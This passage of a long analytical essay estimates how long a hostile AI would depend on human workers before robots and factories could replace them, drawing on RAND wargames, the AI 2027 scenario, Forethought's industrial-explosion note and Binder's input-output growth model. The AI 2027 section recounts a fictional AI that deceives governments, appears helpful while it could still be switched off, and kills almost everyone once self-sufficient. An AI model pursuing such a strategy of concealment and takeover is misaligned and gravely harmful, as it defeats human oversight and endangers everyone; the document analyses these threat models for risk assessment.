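The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these capabilities would fail. It would need the last because some people would survive society's initial collapse, so the AI would have to keep acting after its maintainers had gone. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's judgement that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could eventually create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident.

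RAND's fourth requirement is less demanding than Cotra's test because an AI would have to outlast the remaining people but would not have to make new chips. If Byrnes is right about scavenging, an AI might meet this requirement decades before it could run a fab.

The Existential Risk Observatory criticised RAND for assuming that an AI would have to kill people to defeat them. Conquerors usually need only show enough strength to make resistance look pointless. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. The Observatory argued that once an AI was in control, it could cause human extinction by any means and over any length of time.

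This is a strong criticism of RAND's conclusion, but the fourth requirement still holds, because the AI would need its workers until machines could replace them. Byrnes's two robots would have to rebuild industry from scrap after everyone had died, while a patient AI in control of a working economy could first have people build the robots and power supplies it needed. Byrnes himself mentions this slower route, in which the world builds more and more chips and robots for a few decades before people die out. The AI would then lose very little by following Heninger's advice to wait, provided it could stay in control for that long.

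## The AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) told a story in *AI 2027* about an AI that waits in this way. They belong to or work with the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group of former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The story gives dates and quantities for almost everything, including robots, so readers can work out how long its AI needs people. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, after researchers find signs that OpenBrain's AI is working against the company. OpenBrain slows down in one and carries on in the other, the "race" ending.

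### From superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months

The race ending has a very fast takeoff:

| Date | Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best engineer in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all cognitive work in AI research |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best person |
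| December 2027 | Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best person |

To forecast each step, the group first estimated how long it would take if only people worked on the software. They then divided by the speed-up they expected from AI doing the work:

time for a step = time with human labour only / average speed-up from AI

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives a 15% chance that the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher takes no time. Otherwise, the median is four years of human work, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years. Counting the 15% as zero gives 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 years. In the scenario the step takes five months, so progress has to be about eight times as fast as people could manage. In March, OpenBrain's algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without AI, rising to ten times in June and 25 times in August, which is roughly consistent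 with the scenario's dates.

Getting from there to a superintelligent AI researcher is much harder. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the scenario, gives an estimate of 19 years for humans working without AI help. That estimate rests on a judgement that this step needs about twice as many doublings of total research effort as an earlier one. The scenario fits those 19 years into three months, an average speed-up of about 76. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if a fraction *s* of a job can't go any faster, the whole job can speed up by at most 1/*s*. For a speed-up of 76, no more than 1.3% of the research could still go at its old pace, and experiments take time to run however clever the researcher is.

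AI 2027 allows for bottlenecks. In March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast, but this only quadruples the speed of progress. The later speed-ups are guesses about AI that nobody has built. AI 2027 says progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story.

AI 2027 describes a software-only takeoff. In the scenario, TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027. Scott Alexander, the co-author who turned the forecasts into a readable story, describes the result in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten) as "a data center full of superintelligences in a world which is otherwise unchanged."

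### A million robots a month

OpenBrain's superintelligence, Agent-5, gets its robots by persuading people to build them. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is developing terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and most regulations don't apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for the high pay, and Agent-5 directs every detail of their work through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new factories' output goes into building more factories. By the end of 2028 the factories are making a million robots a month.

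In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the first robots come from converted car factories. The United States makes about a million cars a month. *AI 2027* estimates that if OpenBrain bought and converted a tenth of the car factories, it might make 100,000 robots a month, or one for every car the factories used to make. Output is then on course to reach a million robots a month by mid-2028. That is a tenfold rise in four or five months, so output would double about every six weeks.

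The two endings don't fit together very well on robot production. The slowdown ending is on course for a million robots a month about six months before the race ending reaches that rate, even though superintelligence arrives four months later in the slowdown ending. The robot total includes driverless vehicles and assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids, and many of the machines can't move around.

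*AI 2027* justifies this pace by comparing it with the Second World War, when car factories switched to making tanks and planes. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes to the scenario, the conversion goes about five times as fast as it did then, because a million superintelligences are managing it. As with the cognitive steps, they divide human time by a speed-up, but this speed-up is far smaller. Alexander's is smaller still. Ford's Willow Run plant was turning out a bomber an hour three years after the government asked for it, and he says that in the story superintelligence makes a similar change in one year. He admits he is sceptical even of that, though he can object only on the basis of "vague heuristics".

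AI 2027 acknowledges that nobody has ever converted assembly lines as fast as the scenario describes. It calls this speed plausible because a superintelligence could be on a call with every worker, explaining which piece to install where, while tracking every supplier's deliveries. It also cites, with "a massive grain of salt", a claim by NVIDIA's chief executive that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time.

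### How fast the robot economy doubles

Once the factories are running, growth depends on how quickly robots and factories can produce more of themselves. AI 2027 estimates a doubling time of about a year if the zones had to supply themselves, and less while they can buy supplies from the human economy or take it apart for materials. The scenario describes economic growth as accelerating by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or 32-fold. It assumes that the present economy doubles every 20 years, which implies a new doubling time of about seven and a half months.

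The one-year figure comes largely from a calculation about a car factory. Tesla's plant in Shanghai has 4.5 million square feet of floor space. The Empire State Building has 2.77 million and weighs 365,000 tons. If the plant weighs as much per square foot, it weighs about 590,000 tons. It makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in about five months.

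But a car factory doesn't make car factories, and the plants that supply its steel, batteries and chips would have to double as well. If those plants weighed four times as much as the car factory (a figure chosen only for illustration), the whole system would need about two years to produce its own weight. Weight is also a poor measure of how hard something is to make. In roughly an hour, the Shanghai plant makes 90 cars, which together weigh about as much as an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, but it couldn't make the machine.

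*AI 2027* says that a doubling time of one year might be much too slow. Some plants and insects double in weeks, and the scenario describes a hypothetical new kind of algae that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. A commenter on *Some quick thoughts AI 2027*, who appears to be the co-author Thomas Larsen, called it a mistake not to give nanotechnology a much larger part in the ending. Nanotechnology would shorten the time that AI still needs people to run its hardware, if the AI could develop it quickly.

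### When the AI stops needing people

The story gives no date for self-sufficiency, but the AI passes Cotra's test by mid-2030, because its industry keeps growing after it kills almost everyone then. It could probably have passed in late 2029, when people realise they are obsolete. At that point a few people still sell things to the robot economy, such as old equipment for scrap, while everyone else pretends to work or lives on a generous basic income. By early 2030 the robots have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean.

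In AI 2027, human-level AI arrives around July 2027, when OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheap AI worker that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. From then, AI still needs people to run its hardware for a little over two years if that need ends in late 2029, or about three years if it ends in mid-2030. Both periods are five months shorter if counted from the arrival of superintelligence.

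People lose control long before this. December 2027 is probably the last month when they have any plausible chance of keeping it. Agent-5 might already be able to stage a coup by then, but people could probably still switch it off, so it prefers to gain influence by giving good advice. It cares more about reliability than speed, since starting to colonise space a few years later would make very little difference to it. Its successor also waits for the robots. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that a hostile AI would want its own industrial base so that it could kill everyone "without the lights going out."

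For about two years, the AI depends on workers who could stop it but don't know they need to. The workers are well paid, and the AI seems to be on their side.

### Would there be enough robots?

By a rough calculation from the story's numbers, the date is possible, but only just. If factories make a million robots a month at the end of 2028, they would make about 17 million in 2029 with output doubling over the year, or about 22 million with output doubling every seven and a half months. Cotra guessed that the AI production stack employs tens of millions of people, so by late 2029 there might be nearly as many robots as workers to replace, and robots can work day and night. But many of the robots are fixed machines, and others would be busy making weapons or building the next round of factories.

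The result depends heavily on how long it takes to convert the first factories. In the story, output reaches a million robots a month about a year after superintelligence, and people are obsolete after roughly one more doubling. The table keeps that single doubling and changes how long each stage takes:

| Time to reach a million robots a month | Superintelligence to obsolescence, if output doubles in 1 year | If it doubles in 2 years |
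|---|---|---|
| 1 year, as in the story | 2 years | 3 years |
| 3 years, as at Willow Run | 4 years | 5 years |
| 5 years, the story's pace without its fivefold speed-up | 6 years | 7 years |

A sceptic who rejects the whole speed-up and assumes twice the doubling time still gets an interval of only seven years. To get an interval of decades, they would have to argue that some part of the stack is much harder to automate than a car factory.

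If recent growth continued, humanoid robot production would reach a million a month in 2030, a little over a year later than in the AI 2027 scenario and without superintelligence. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. A million a month is 750 times the 2025 rate, which would take between nine and ten doublings. The trend may not hold, because it began from a tiny base. The type of robot also matters a great deal, since the world already makes 33 million wheeled robots a year and they have replaced few miners.

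Before his conversation with Cotra, Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, but that it would not have enough robots to use them. Cotra replied in the conversation that today's humanoid robots are not very useful, and that she leans towards blaming their brains more than their bodies. If she is right, better AI would make every existing robot more useful at once, which supports the scenario's fast start.

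Chip factories (fabs) are a bigger problem for the scenario than the number of robots. "AI 2027" discusses new mines, including robots that strip the seabed for minerals, and large numbers of solar panels, but it says little about how robots would learn to run a fab. Only about two years pass between superintelligence and late 2029, which is less time than people need to build a single fab. Agent-5 could have human technicians run the existing fabs in the meantime, but those technicians would then be the last people it needed, and the scenario doesn't explain when or how it replaces them.

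### How the forecasts have changed

Even when the story came out, its timeline was faster than most of its authors expected. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. He said he and some of the others also expected automation to be slower than in the story.

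At first, the revisions pushed the dates back. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used two models to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. After feedback in May 2025, Lifland's medians from these models moved from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

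*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The group judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, but a critic at Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group itself estimated that AI was giving only 17% of the predicted boost to people's work.

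By August 2026 the group estimated the overall pace at 70–90%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was November 2027, while Lifland's was still January 2030. They also changed their model to include the time needed to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software, which lowered their estimated probability of very fast takeoffs.

Less than three months later, the forecast timelines became much shorter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relied mainly on a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had given this less than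 a 4% chance of happening by November.

In the update, all the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives a date of July or September 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, compared with August 2027 in the story. Their other simple methods give dates as late as mid-2028.

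These revisions all concern cognitive milestones. They change when the interval would begin, but not the story's figures for converting factories, making robots or doubling the robot economy.

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next scenario, gives a newer picture of the physical economy. It is a recommendation, not a prediction, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. The group therefore seems to stand by a doubling time of about a year, even without superintelligence running the factories. On that path, machines would do most of the physical work long before 2040, and superintelligence might need people only briefly, if at all.

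If AI reaches the story's cognitive milestones on time or early, it could need people to run its hardware for longer than in the story. AI 2027 assumes that by 2027 several companies, such as Tesla, would have built large fleets of robots and the factories to make them, which would give AI plenty of data for designing better ones. If Epoch AI's trend holds, the world would make about 256,000 humanoids in 2027, or 21,000 a month, which is about a fifth of the monthly output of the first converted car factories in the story. A superintelligence that arrived in early 2027 would start with even fewer robots.

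## Forethought's three stages from human labour to self-copying factories

*AI 2027* puts a date on nearly every step of its robot build-up. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, studied the same process in general terms for Forethought. An industrial explosion is growth in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots at an increasing pace. Davidson and Hadshar called their work a rough research note and shared it to get feedback. They divide the build-up into three stages:

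| Stage | Who does the physical work | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People, following instructions from AI | People can work only so efficiently |
| Fully autonomous robot factories | Robots, with a shrinking share left to people | Robots can build large machines only so fast |
| Nanotechnology | Machines on an atomic scale | Matter and energy run short |

### Why factories lag behind software

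Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate cognitive work first because the tasks are less varied and there is more data to learn from. Forethought puts the software loop before chip production for much the same reasons. AI research can also happen entirely on a computer.

Forethought also expects the industrial explosion to be slower at first, partly because robots improve more slowly than AI. It guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. By its figures, AI algorithms take a year or less, and AI chips double their calculations per dollar about every two years. A commenter on the forum version of *The industrial explosion* pointed out that the best chips since 2008 had taken more like four or five years, and the person who replied agreed. If so, chips improve no faster than robots, and the claim that AI improves faster depends on algorithms.

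Copying speed is probably a bigger difference. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies straight away, but a company with a perfect design for a humanoid robot would need years to make millions of them.

### AI-directed human labour

In the first stage, AI directs manual workers through cameras and microphones, much as it does in *AI 2027*. It also reorganises factories and coordinates large projects. This needs no new robots, so it could start as soon as AI is clever enough. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

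- Workers become about 2 times as productive. In studies of mostly manual jobs, the very best workers (three standard deviations above the mean) produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average.
- Firms become about 3 times as productive. Those two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as average. Davidson and Hadshar don't go to three because AI can't quickly replace a firm's old equipment.
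- The number of manual workers doubles, as people who have lost desk jobs to AI move into physical work.

Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to 10. The summary of the forum version expects the gain within a few years.

A tenfold rise seems high for the heavy industry that AI hardware needs. The gains overlap, since a firm may be productive partly because it employs good workers. Twice as many people sharing the same machines would usually produce less than twice as much. One forum commenter noted that metal and chemical plants typically run day and night already, so better-instructed workers wouldn't get much more out of them. They thought a tenfold rise was feasible only if factories switched to more valuable products, such as robots instead of cars. They also doubted that the manual workforce could double, because manual workers already far outnumber desk workers worldwide and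 many desk workers would prefer to live on benefits. Without that doubling, the gains multiply to sixfold.

Another commenter objected that people need muscle memory, which they can't get from instructions. One person who replied conceded that it was unclear whether AI advice could bring ordinary workers up to the level of the best.

The estimate may also be too low. David Manheim argued that it assumes workers' productivity follows a normal distribution, when a few workers might be many times more productive than average. The gain could also be larger in poor countries, where firms have further to catch up. In reply, the authors' side agreed that the analysis fits the United States better than other countries.

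How quickly this happens depends on regulation and on whether people accept taking direction from a machine. Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discussed the industrial explosion in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeCast*. They considered why authoritarian governments might have an advantage, and whether one could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial race.

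However large the gain, AI in this stage depends on human physical labour as much as it does today. It has replaced the planners and supervisors, but people still lay the cables and repair the pumps, and more people do this work than before. If everyone died at the end of this stage, an economy ten times the size of today's would stop as quickly as today's would.

The stage could still prepare AI to do without human labour. The extra output could include many robots, and the workers' cameras would record physical skills that nobody has written down. Davidson and Hadshar mention this data as a way to improve the advice workers get, but it could also help train the workers' replacements.

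### Factories that copy themselves

Once people are working about as efficiently as they can, machines have to meet any further demand for physical labour. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to take over gradually, with people keeping the jobs where they have the greatest advantage until robots are better than the best workers at everything. They add that people might choose to stop working before then.

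At full automation, the robots can collectively copy themselves without any single robot having to build another. One factory might make motors for a second factory's machines, which make bearings for a third factory's robots, and together the factories produce more of everything in the network. Hanson's objection to a single factory that makes everything doesn't apply to a network like this.

Many of the first robots would probably be humanoid because most equipment suits human hands. Later factories could use robots of whatever shape works best.

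### Two estimates of the first doubling

The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, with people doing most of the work. Davidson and Hadshar made two estimates of how fast a stock of self-copying robots would grow. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control the machines.

The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value added per year

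Physical capital means buildings and equipment, and value added is what a factory's output is worth beyond the materials it buys. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion a year could, in principle, pay for a copy of itself in a year. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of capital, which gives 2.1 years. (The research note prints these figures in billions, but the ratio is the same.)

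Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this calculation because complex factories often take more than a year to build, and because it leaves out wages, which are roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. They think running the factories day and night would more than make up for the wages. Better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, so they settle on a doubling time of about a year or less.

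However, manufacturing capital is only part of what would have to double. Robots would also need more power stations, mines and railways, and power companies in particular use a lot of capital for each dollar of value they add. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* reports that a later calculation by Damon Binder, which accounts for how industries supply each other, also gives a doubling time of roughly a year.

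The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would put in three times as many hours, and with AI control it might be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

That is too fast, because the $100,000 covers only a small slice of the factory that made the robot. Companies spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years of production. Robots that doubled in number every year would need to build a whole new set of factories every year, and so would have to pay ten years' worth of factory costs in one. If *f* is the share of the robot's price that pays for factories and *T* is the doubling time in years, the robot covers its full cost when:

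240,000 × *T* = 100,000 × [(1 − *f*) + *f* × 10/*T*]

*T* is about 1.1 years if factories account for a fifth of the price, about 1.6 years if they account for half, and only about two years if they account for all of it. These figures fit Davidson and Hadshar's corrected range of one to two years, which also allows for the extra cost of building in a hurry. They then suppose that half the price of a robot currently goes towards human thinking, which AI would do almost for free. This brings their estimate back to about a year or less.

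Forethought rightly puts less weight on this method. The $240,000 figure is based on wages in an economy where labour is scarce. With a billion robots, each one's work would probably sell for much less.

Davidson and Hadshar give inconsistent estimates of the first doubling time: "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. They also note in the appendix that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high, which suggests that a two-year doubling time is achievable even with human workers.

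A larger uncertainty is how much output would be reinvested. A commenter defending the analysis on the forum said that it implicitly assumes robots and factories put all their output into making more robots and factories. Today's economy reinvests about 20% and consumes the rest. At that rate, each doubling would take five years instead of one. The one-year figure therefore applies to a society, or an AI, that puts industrial growth above almost everything else. *AI 2027* makes a similar assumption about its special economic zones, so the agreement between the two on a doubling time of about a year is weaker evidence than it looks.

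### How growth could speed up

If robots never became easier to make, their doubling time would stay the same. If they became twice as easy to make, it would halve. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how soon this would happen from experience curves, which show how the cost of a product falls as people make more of it. They had no trustworthy data for robots, so they collected figures for other industries:

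| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer and other hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |

The figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy count doublings of research spending instead of units produced. A commenter thought the chip figure was wrong, since halving the cost every 0.2 doublings would mean costs fell by 97% with each doubling. The usual estimate for chips is a fall of 20–30% per doubling, so halving the cost takes two to three doublings. Davidson and Hadshar treat chips as an outlier anyway, and conclude that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled.

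The table below shows what this would mean if the first doubling took one year and later ones became steadily shorter. If the first doubling took three years, all the times would triple.

| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Time for 16 times as many robots | Time for about 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 2.9 years | 4.4 years |
| 5 | 3.3 years | 5.8 years |
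| Robots never get easier to make | 4 years | 10 years |

Learning makes a huge difference over ten doublings but a much smaller one over four. If AI needs only a few doublings to replace its human workers, the length of the interval depends mainly on how long the first doubling takes.

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate how fast robots could eventually double in number. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to build an economy. Fruit flies have brains and take about a week to grow from egg to adult. A female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a pair could become about 200 adults in eight days, doubling roughly once a day. Rats take about six weeks. They conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Carl Shulman makes a similar comparison in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* and suggests that a doubling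 time of a few months for a machine economy could be a conservative estimate.

Davidson and Hadshar called a doubling time of days or weeks an upper bound on speed. A forum commenter asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, since nobody treats a cheetah's speed as a limit for machines. The reply accepted that "upper bound" was wrong, but added that the estimate could also be too optimistic, because a fruit fly can't build a factory. Another commenter noted that animals eat food that already contains complex molecules, whereas industry must extract its materials from rock, which might take around 100 times as much energy per kilogram. But plants don't have that advantage either, and duckweed can double in a day or two on sunlight, air and water with dissolved minerals.

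In the third stage, nanotechnology, machines would be small enough to reach such speeds. Davidson and MacAskill also discussed the case for weekly doubling, and limits from natural resources, in their 2026 podcast. AI would have stopped needing people long before then, unless nanotechnology came first.

A reply in the forum discussion granted some chance of going straight from human labour to nanotechnology or advanced small-scale biotechnology, and said the three stages weren't meant to rule this out. AI would then need people to run its hardware only until that technology was developed, and large robot factories wouldn't have to come first.

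### Mines, solar panels and other slow capital

Davidson and Hadshar warn that their extrapolation covers robots but not the factories, machines and infrastructure around them. If some essential type of capital gets cheaper more slowly than average and nothing can replace it, growth will slow to match. Lithography machines are an obvious candidate in the AI production stack.

Forum commenters suggested others. One pointed out that a new mine takes more than a decade from exploration to a finished feasibility study, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. The reply was that a three-year building time doesn't prevent annual doubling, because robots could build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before.

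This works arithmetically, but it requires a lot of early building. If the economy doubles every *T* years and a mine takes *L* years to build, the mines under construction have to outnumber the working ones by:

2^(*L*/*T*) − 1

With *L* at three years and *T* at one, seven mines would be under construction for every one in use. Including the decade of exploration and studies would raise the ratio to more than a thousand to one. Robots could work faster than people, and some of the delay is bureaucratic, but fast growth might still have to wait for the first round of new mines.

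Energy could also limit how fast factories copy themselves. A solar panel takes between one and four years to generate as much energy as it took to make, according to research that another commenter cited. A factory running only on solar power therefore couldn't copy itself faster than that with current panels, and storage for cloudy days would slow it further. The figure for a wind turbine in Brazil was about half a year. Duckweed grows much faster than this on sunlight, so physics allows faster solar-powered growth, but the first robot factories would have to use existing panels.

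Davidson and Hadshar expect substitutes and better mining to keep raw-material shortages from stopping growth. That is reasonable, but it gives less reason to rule out a delay of three or five years, which would be a large part of the interval.

### Where the interval ends

The second stage begins while people still do the work that robots do badly. By Cotra's test, the interval ends later in that stage, when robots take over the last physical job that AI hardware depends on.

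Davidson and Hadshar's doubling times describe robots that already need no human help, so strictly they apply only after the interval has ended. They are still a rough guide to the build-up before then, because Davidson and Hadshar expect human workers and converted factories to make early growth faster, if anything. But they don't show how long the hardest jobs would take to automate, and a country could have plenty of robots while still needing a few thousand people to tune the equipment in its chip factories.

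Davidson and Hadshar give no length for either stage, and the time axis of their main chart has no dates. An example with made-up starting points gives some idea. Suppose that AI-directed human labour lasts three years and leaves a million robots that can each do a worker's job. Suppose also that the production stack needs 16 million, which is plausible if tens of millions of people work in it now and robots work day and night. That takes four doublings. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, as the figure for the whole economy suggests, the results are:

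| First doubling | Robot build-up | Total interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years | 6 years |
| 3 years | 9 years | 12 years |
| 5 years, with only 20% of output reinvested | 15 years | 18 years |

The stages could overlap, which would shorten the total time. A commenter on the forum version noted that some machines may be built before there is AI good enough to run them. If human-level AI arrived now, for example, it could drive every Tesla already on the road. A slow takeoff would probably mean more such machines exist by the time human-level AI arrives.

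A fast takeoff could also shorten the build-up by producing superintelligence, whereas the analysis assumes AI only as good as the best people. A commenter defending the analysis suggested that superintelligence might learn ten times as much from each robot it made, as a one-off gain. On the same experience curve, that would cut the doubling time by slightly more than half, so the three-year build-up would take about a year and a half and the nine-year one about four years.

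The other commenter in that exchange expected the advantage to keep growing. Earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures to get a rope bridge right, but modern engineers can calculate its strength and succeed the first time. The person replying also found this plausible. If it applies to robots, a superintelligence might skip most of the trial and error that experience curves measure, though it would still have to wait for the factories to be built.

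## Binder's calculation of how fast a fully automated economy could grow

Davidson and Hadshar's main estimate counts only the capital that manufacturers own. Damon Binder has calculated how fast the whole supply chain could grow. Binder, who trained as a physicist, is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. In 2026 he published a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, followed in August by a summary for the newsletter AI Frontiers. Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an economy in which machines did all the work could double its physical output about every year without any new technology.

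Binder starts from human-level AI and assumes it could also control robots, because doing every remote job already takes spatial reasoning, physical prediction and quick reactions. He thinks robot bodies are already good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through machines, but these machines lacked a cheap controller.

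### What each industry buys from every other

Input-output tables record what every industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, give the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. The US government surveys businesses every five years to compile the tables, and the latest detailed set covers 402 industries in 2017.

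In 1945 Leontief used the method to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could rearm.

Binder uses the dollar figures as a stand-in for physical quantities such as tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours. He doesn't try to forecast GDP, because goods would become so cheap that their prices would no longer be a useful guide to factory output.

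### The fastest balanced growth

The mathematics comes from John von Neumann, who presented it at a Princeton seminar in 1932. The English version of his paper, von Neumann (1945), *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, is a translation from German. Suppose that people consume nothing and every industry grows at the same rate. An industry's output then has only three uses:

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital for growth

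This has to hold for every product at once. For product *i*:

*x*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*a*ᵢⱼ + *w*ᵢⱼ + *g* × *b*ᵢⱼ) × *x*ⱼ

Here *x*ᵢ is the yearly output of product *i*, and *g* is the growth rate. For each unit it makes, industry *j* uses up *a*ᵢⱼ of product *i*, needs *w*ᵢⱼ more to replace worn-out capital, and must hold *b*ᵢⱼ as capital. In an economy where every industry depends on the others, only one value of *g* allows all the equations to hold with every output above zero. This value, called the von Neumann growth rate, is the fastest growth the economy can sustain, and the doubling time is about 0.69/*g*.

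An invented economy with two industries shows how this works. One industry makes machines and the other generates power:

- Making one machine uses up 0.25 units of power.
- An industry that makes one machine a year has to hold 0.5 machines.
- Generating one unit of power a year takes 3 machines and uses up nothing.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

If the economy makes *x* machines a year, it needs 0.25*x* units of power. The power plants therefore hold 0.75*x* machines and the machine makers hold 0.5*x*, which adds up to 1.25*x*. The new machines have to replace the tenth that wears out and also provide for growth:

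*x* = (0.1 + *g*) × 1.25*x*

Dividing by 1.25*x* gives 0.8 = 0.1 + *g*, so *g* is 0.7 and the economy doubles in about a year. If a unit of power took six machines instead of three, *g* would fall to 0.4 and doubling would take 1.7 years. Although power is only an input here, the equipment it needs slows the growth of the whole economy.

### About a year to double

Binder's main calculation does the same for 398 of the 402 industries, and for robots and computing, two industries he adds to replace human labour. A robot costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock, so at $30 an hour it pays for itself in about six weeks. An eight-GPU server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. To get the figure of 130, Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, at least ten times Byrnes's estimate.

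The result depends on how many hours plants run and on what else the calculation includes. In the table, each row adds one more complication to those above it:

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with plants run as now | With plants run day and night, stopping for maintenance | With no stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
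| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.55 years |
| Doubled equipment needs in mining and fuel extraction | 1.4 years | 1 year | 0.6 years |
| Delays in building and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Some output consumed | 3 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Binder expects robots to keep plants running for a number of hours between those in the last two columns. "About a year" is therefore a fair summary if the economy reinvests everything, but the figure would be three years with today's working hours and a fairly ordinary amount of consumption.

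Binder calculates that if robots could run factories, an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. Plants that ran day and night and reinvested everything would double in about ten months. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it reinvests about a fifth of its output, and most of that only replaces worn-out equipment. Building more factories would be pointless without workers to run them.

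Construction delays slow growth because steel in a half-built factory produces nothing. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. The average delay before material becomes useful is about half the building time, since builders install much of it near the end. Even if buildings took an average of two years to become useful and equipment took six months, output would double in about a year and a half with plants running day and night.

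Fuel is a bigger constraint than metal. The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%, and Binder expects copper mines in an economy ten times as large to need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne. But he puts mining at only about 1% of output, and iron is plentiful. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and building four times today's stock of capital would largely exhaust the rest.

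If solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants replaced fossil fuels, the economy's doubling time would be closer to two years at today's production costs. Binder's solar case includes only four hours of battery storage. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* called this far too little for reliable power, and Binder agreed, so a solar-powered economy might grow even more slowly.

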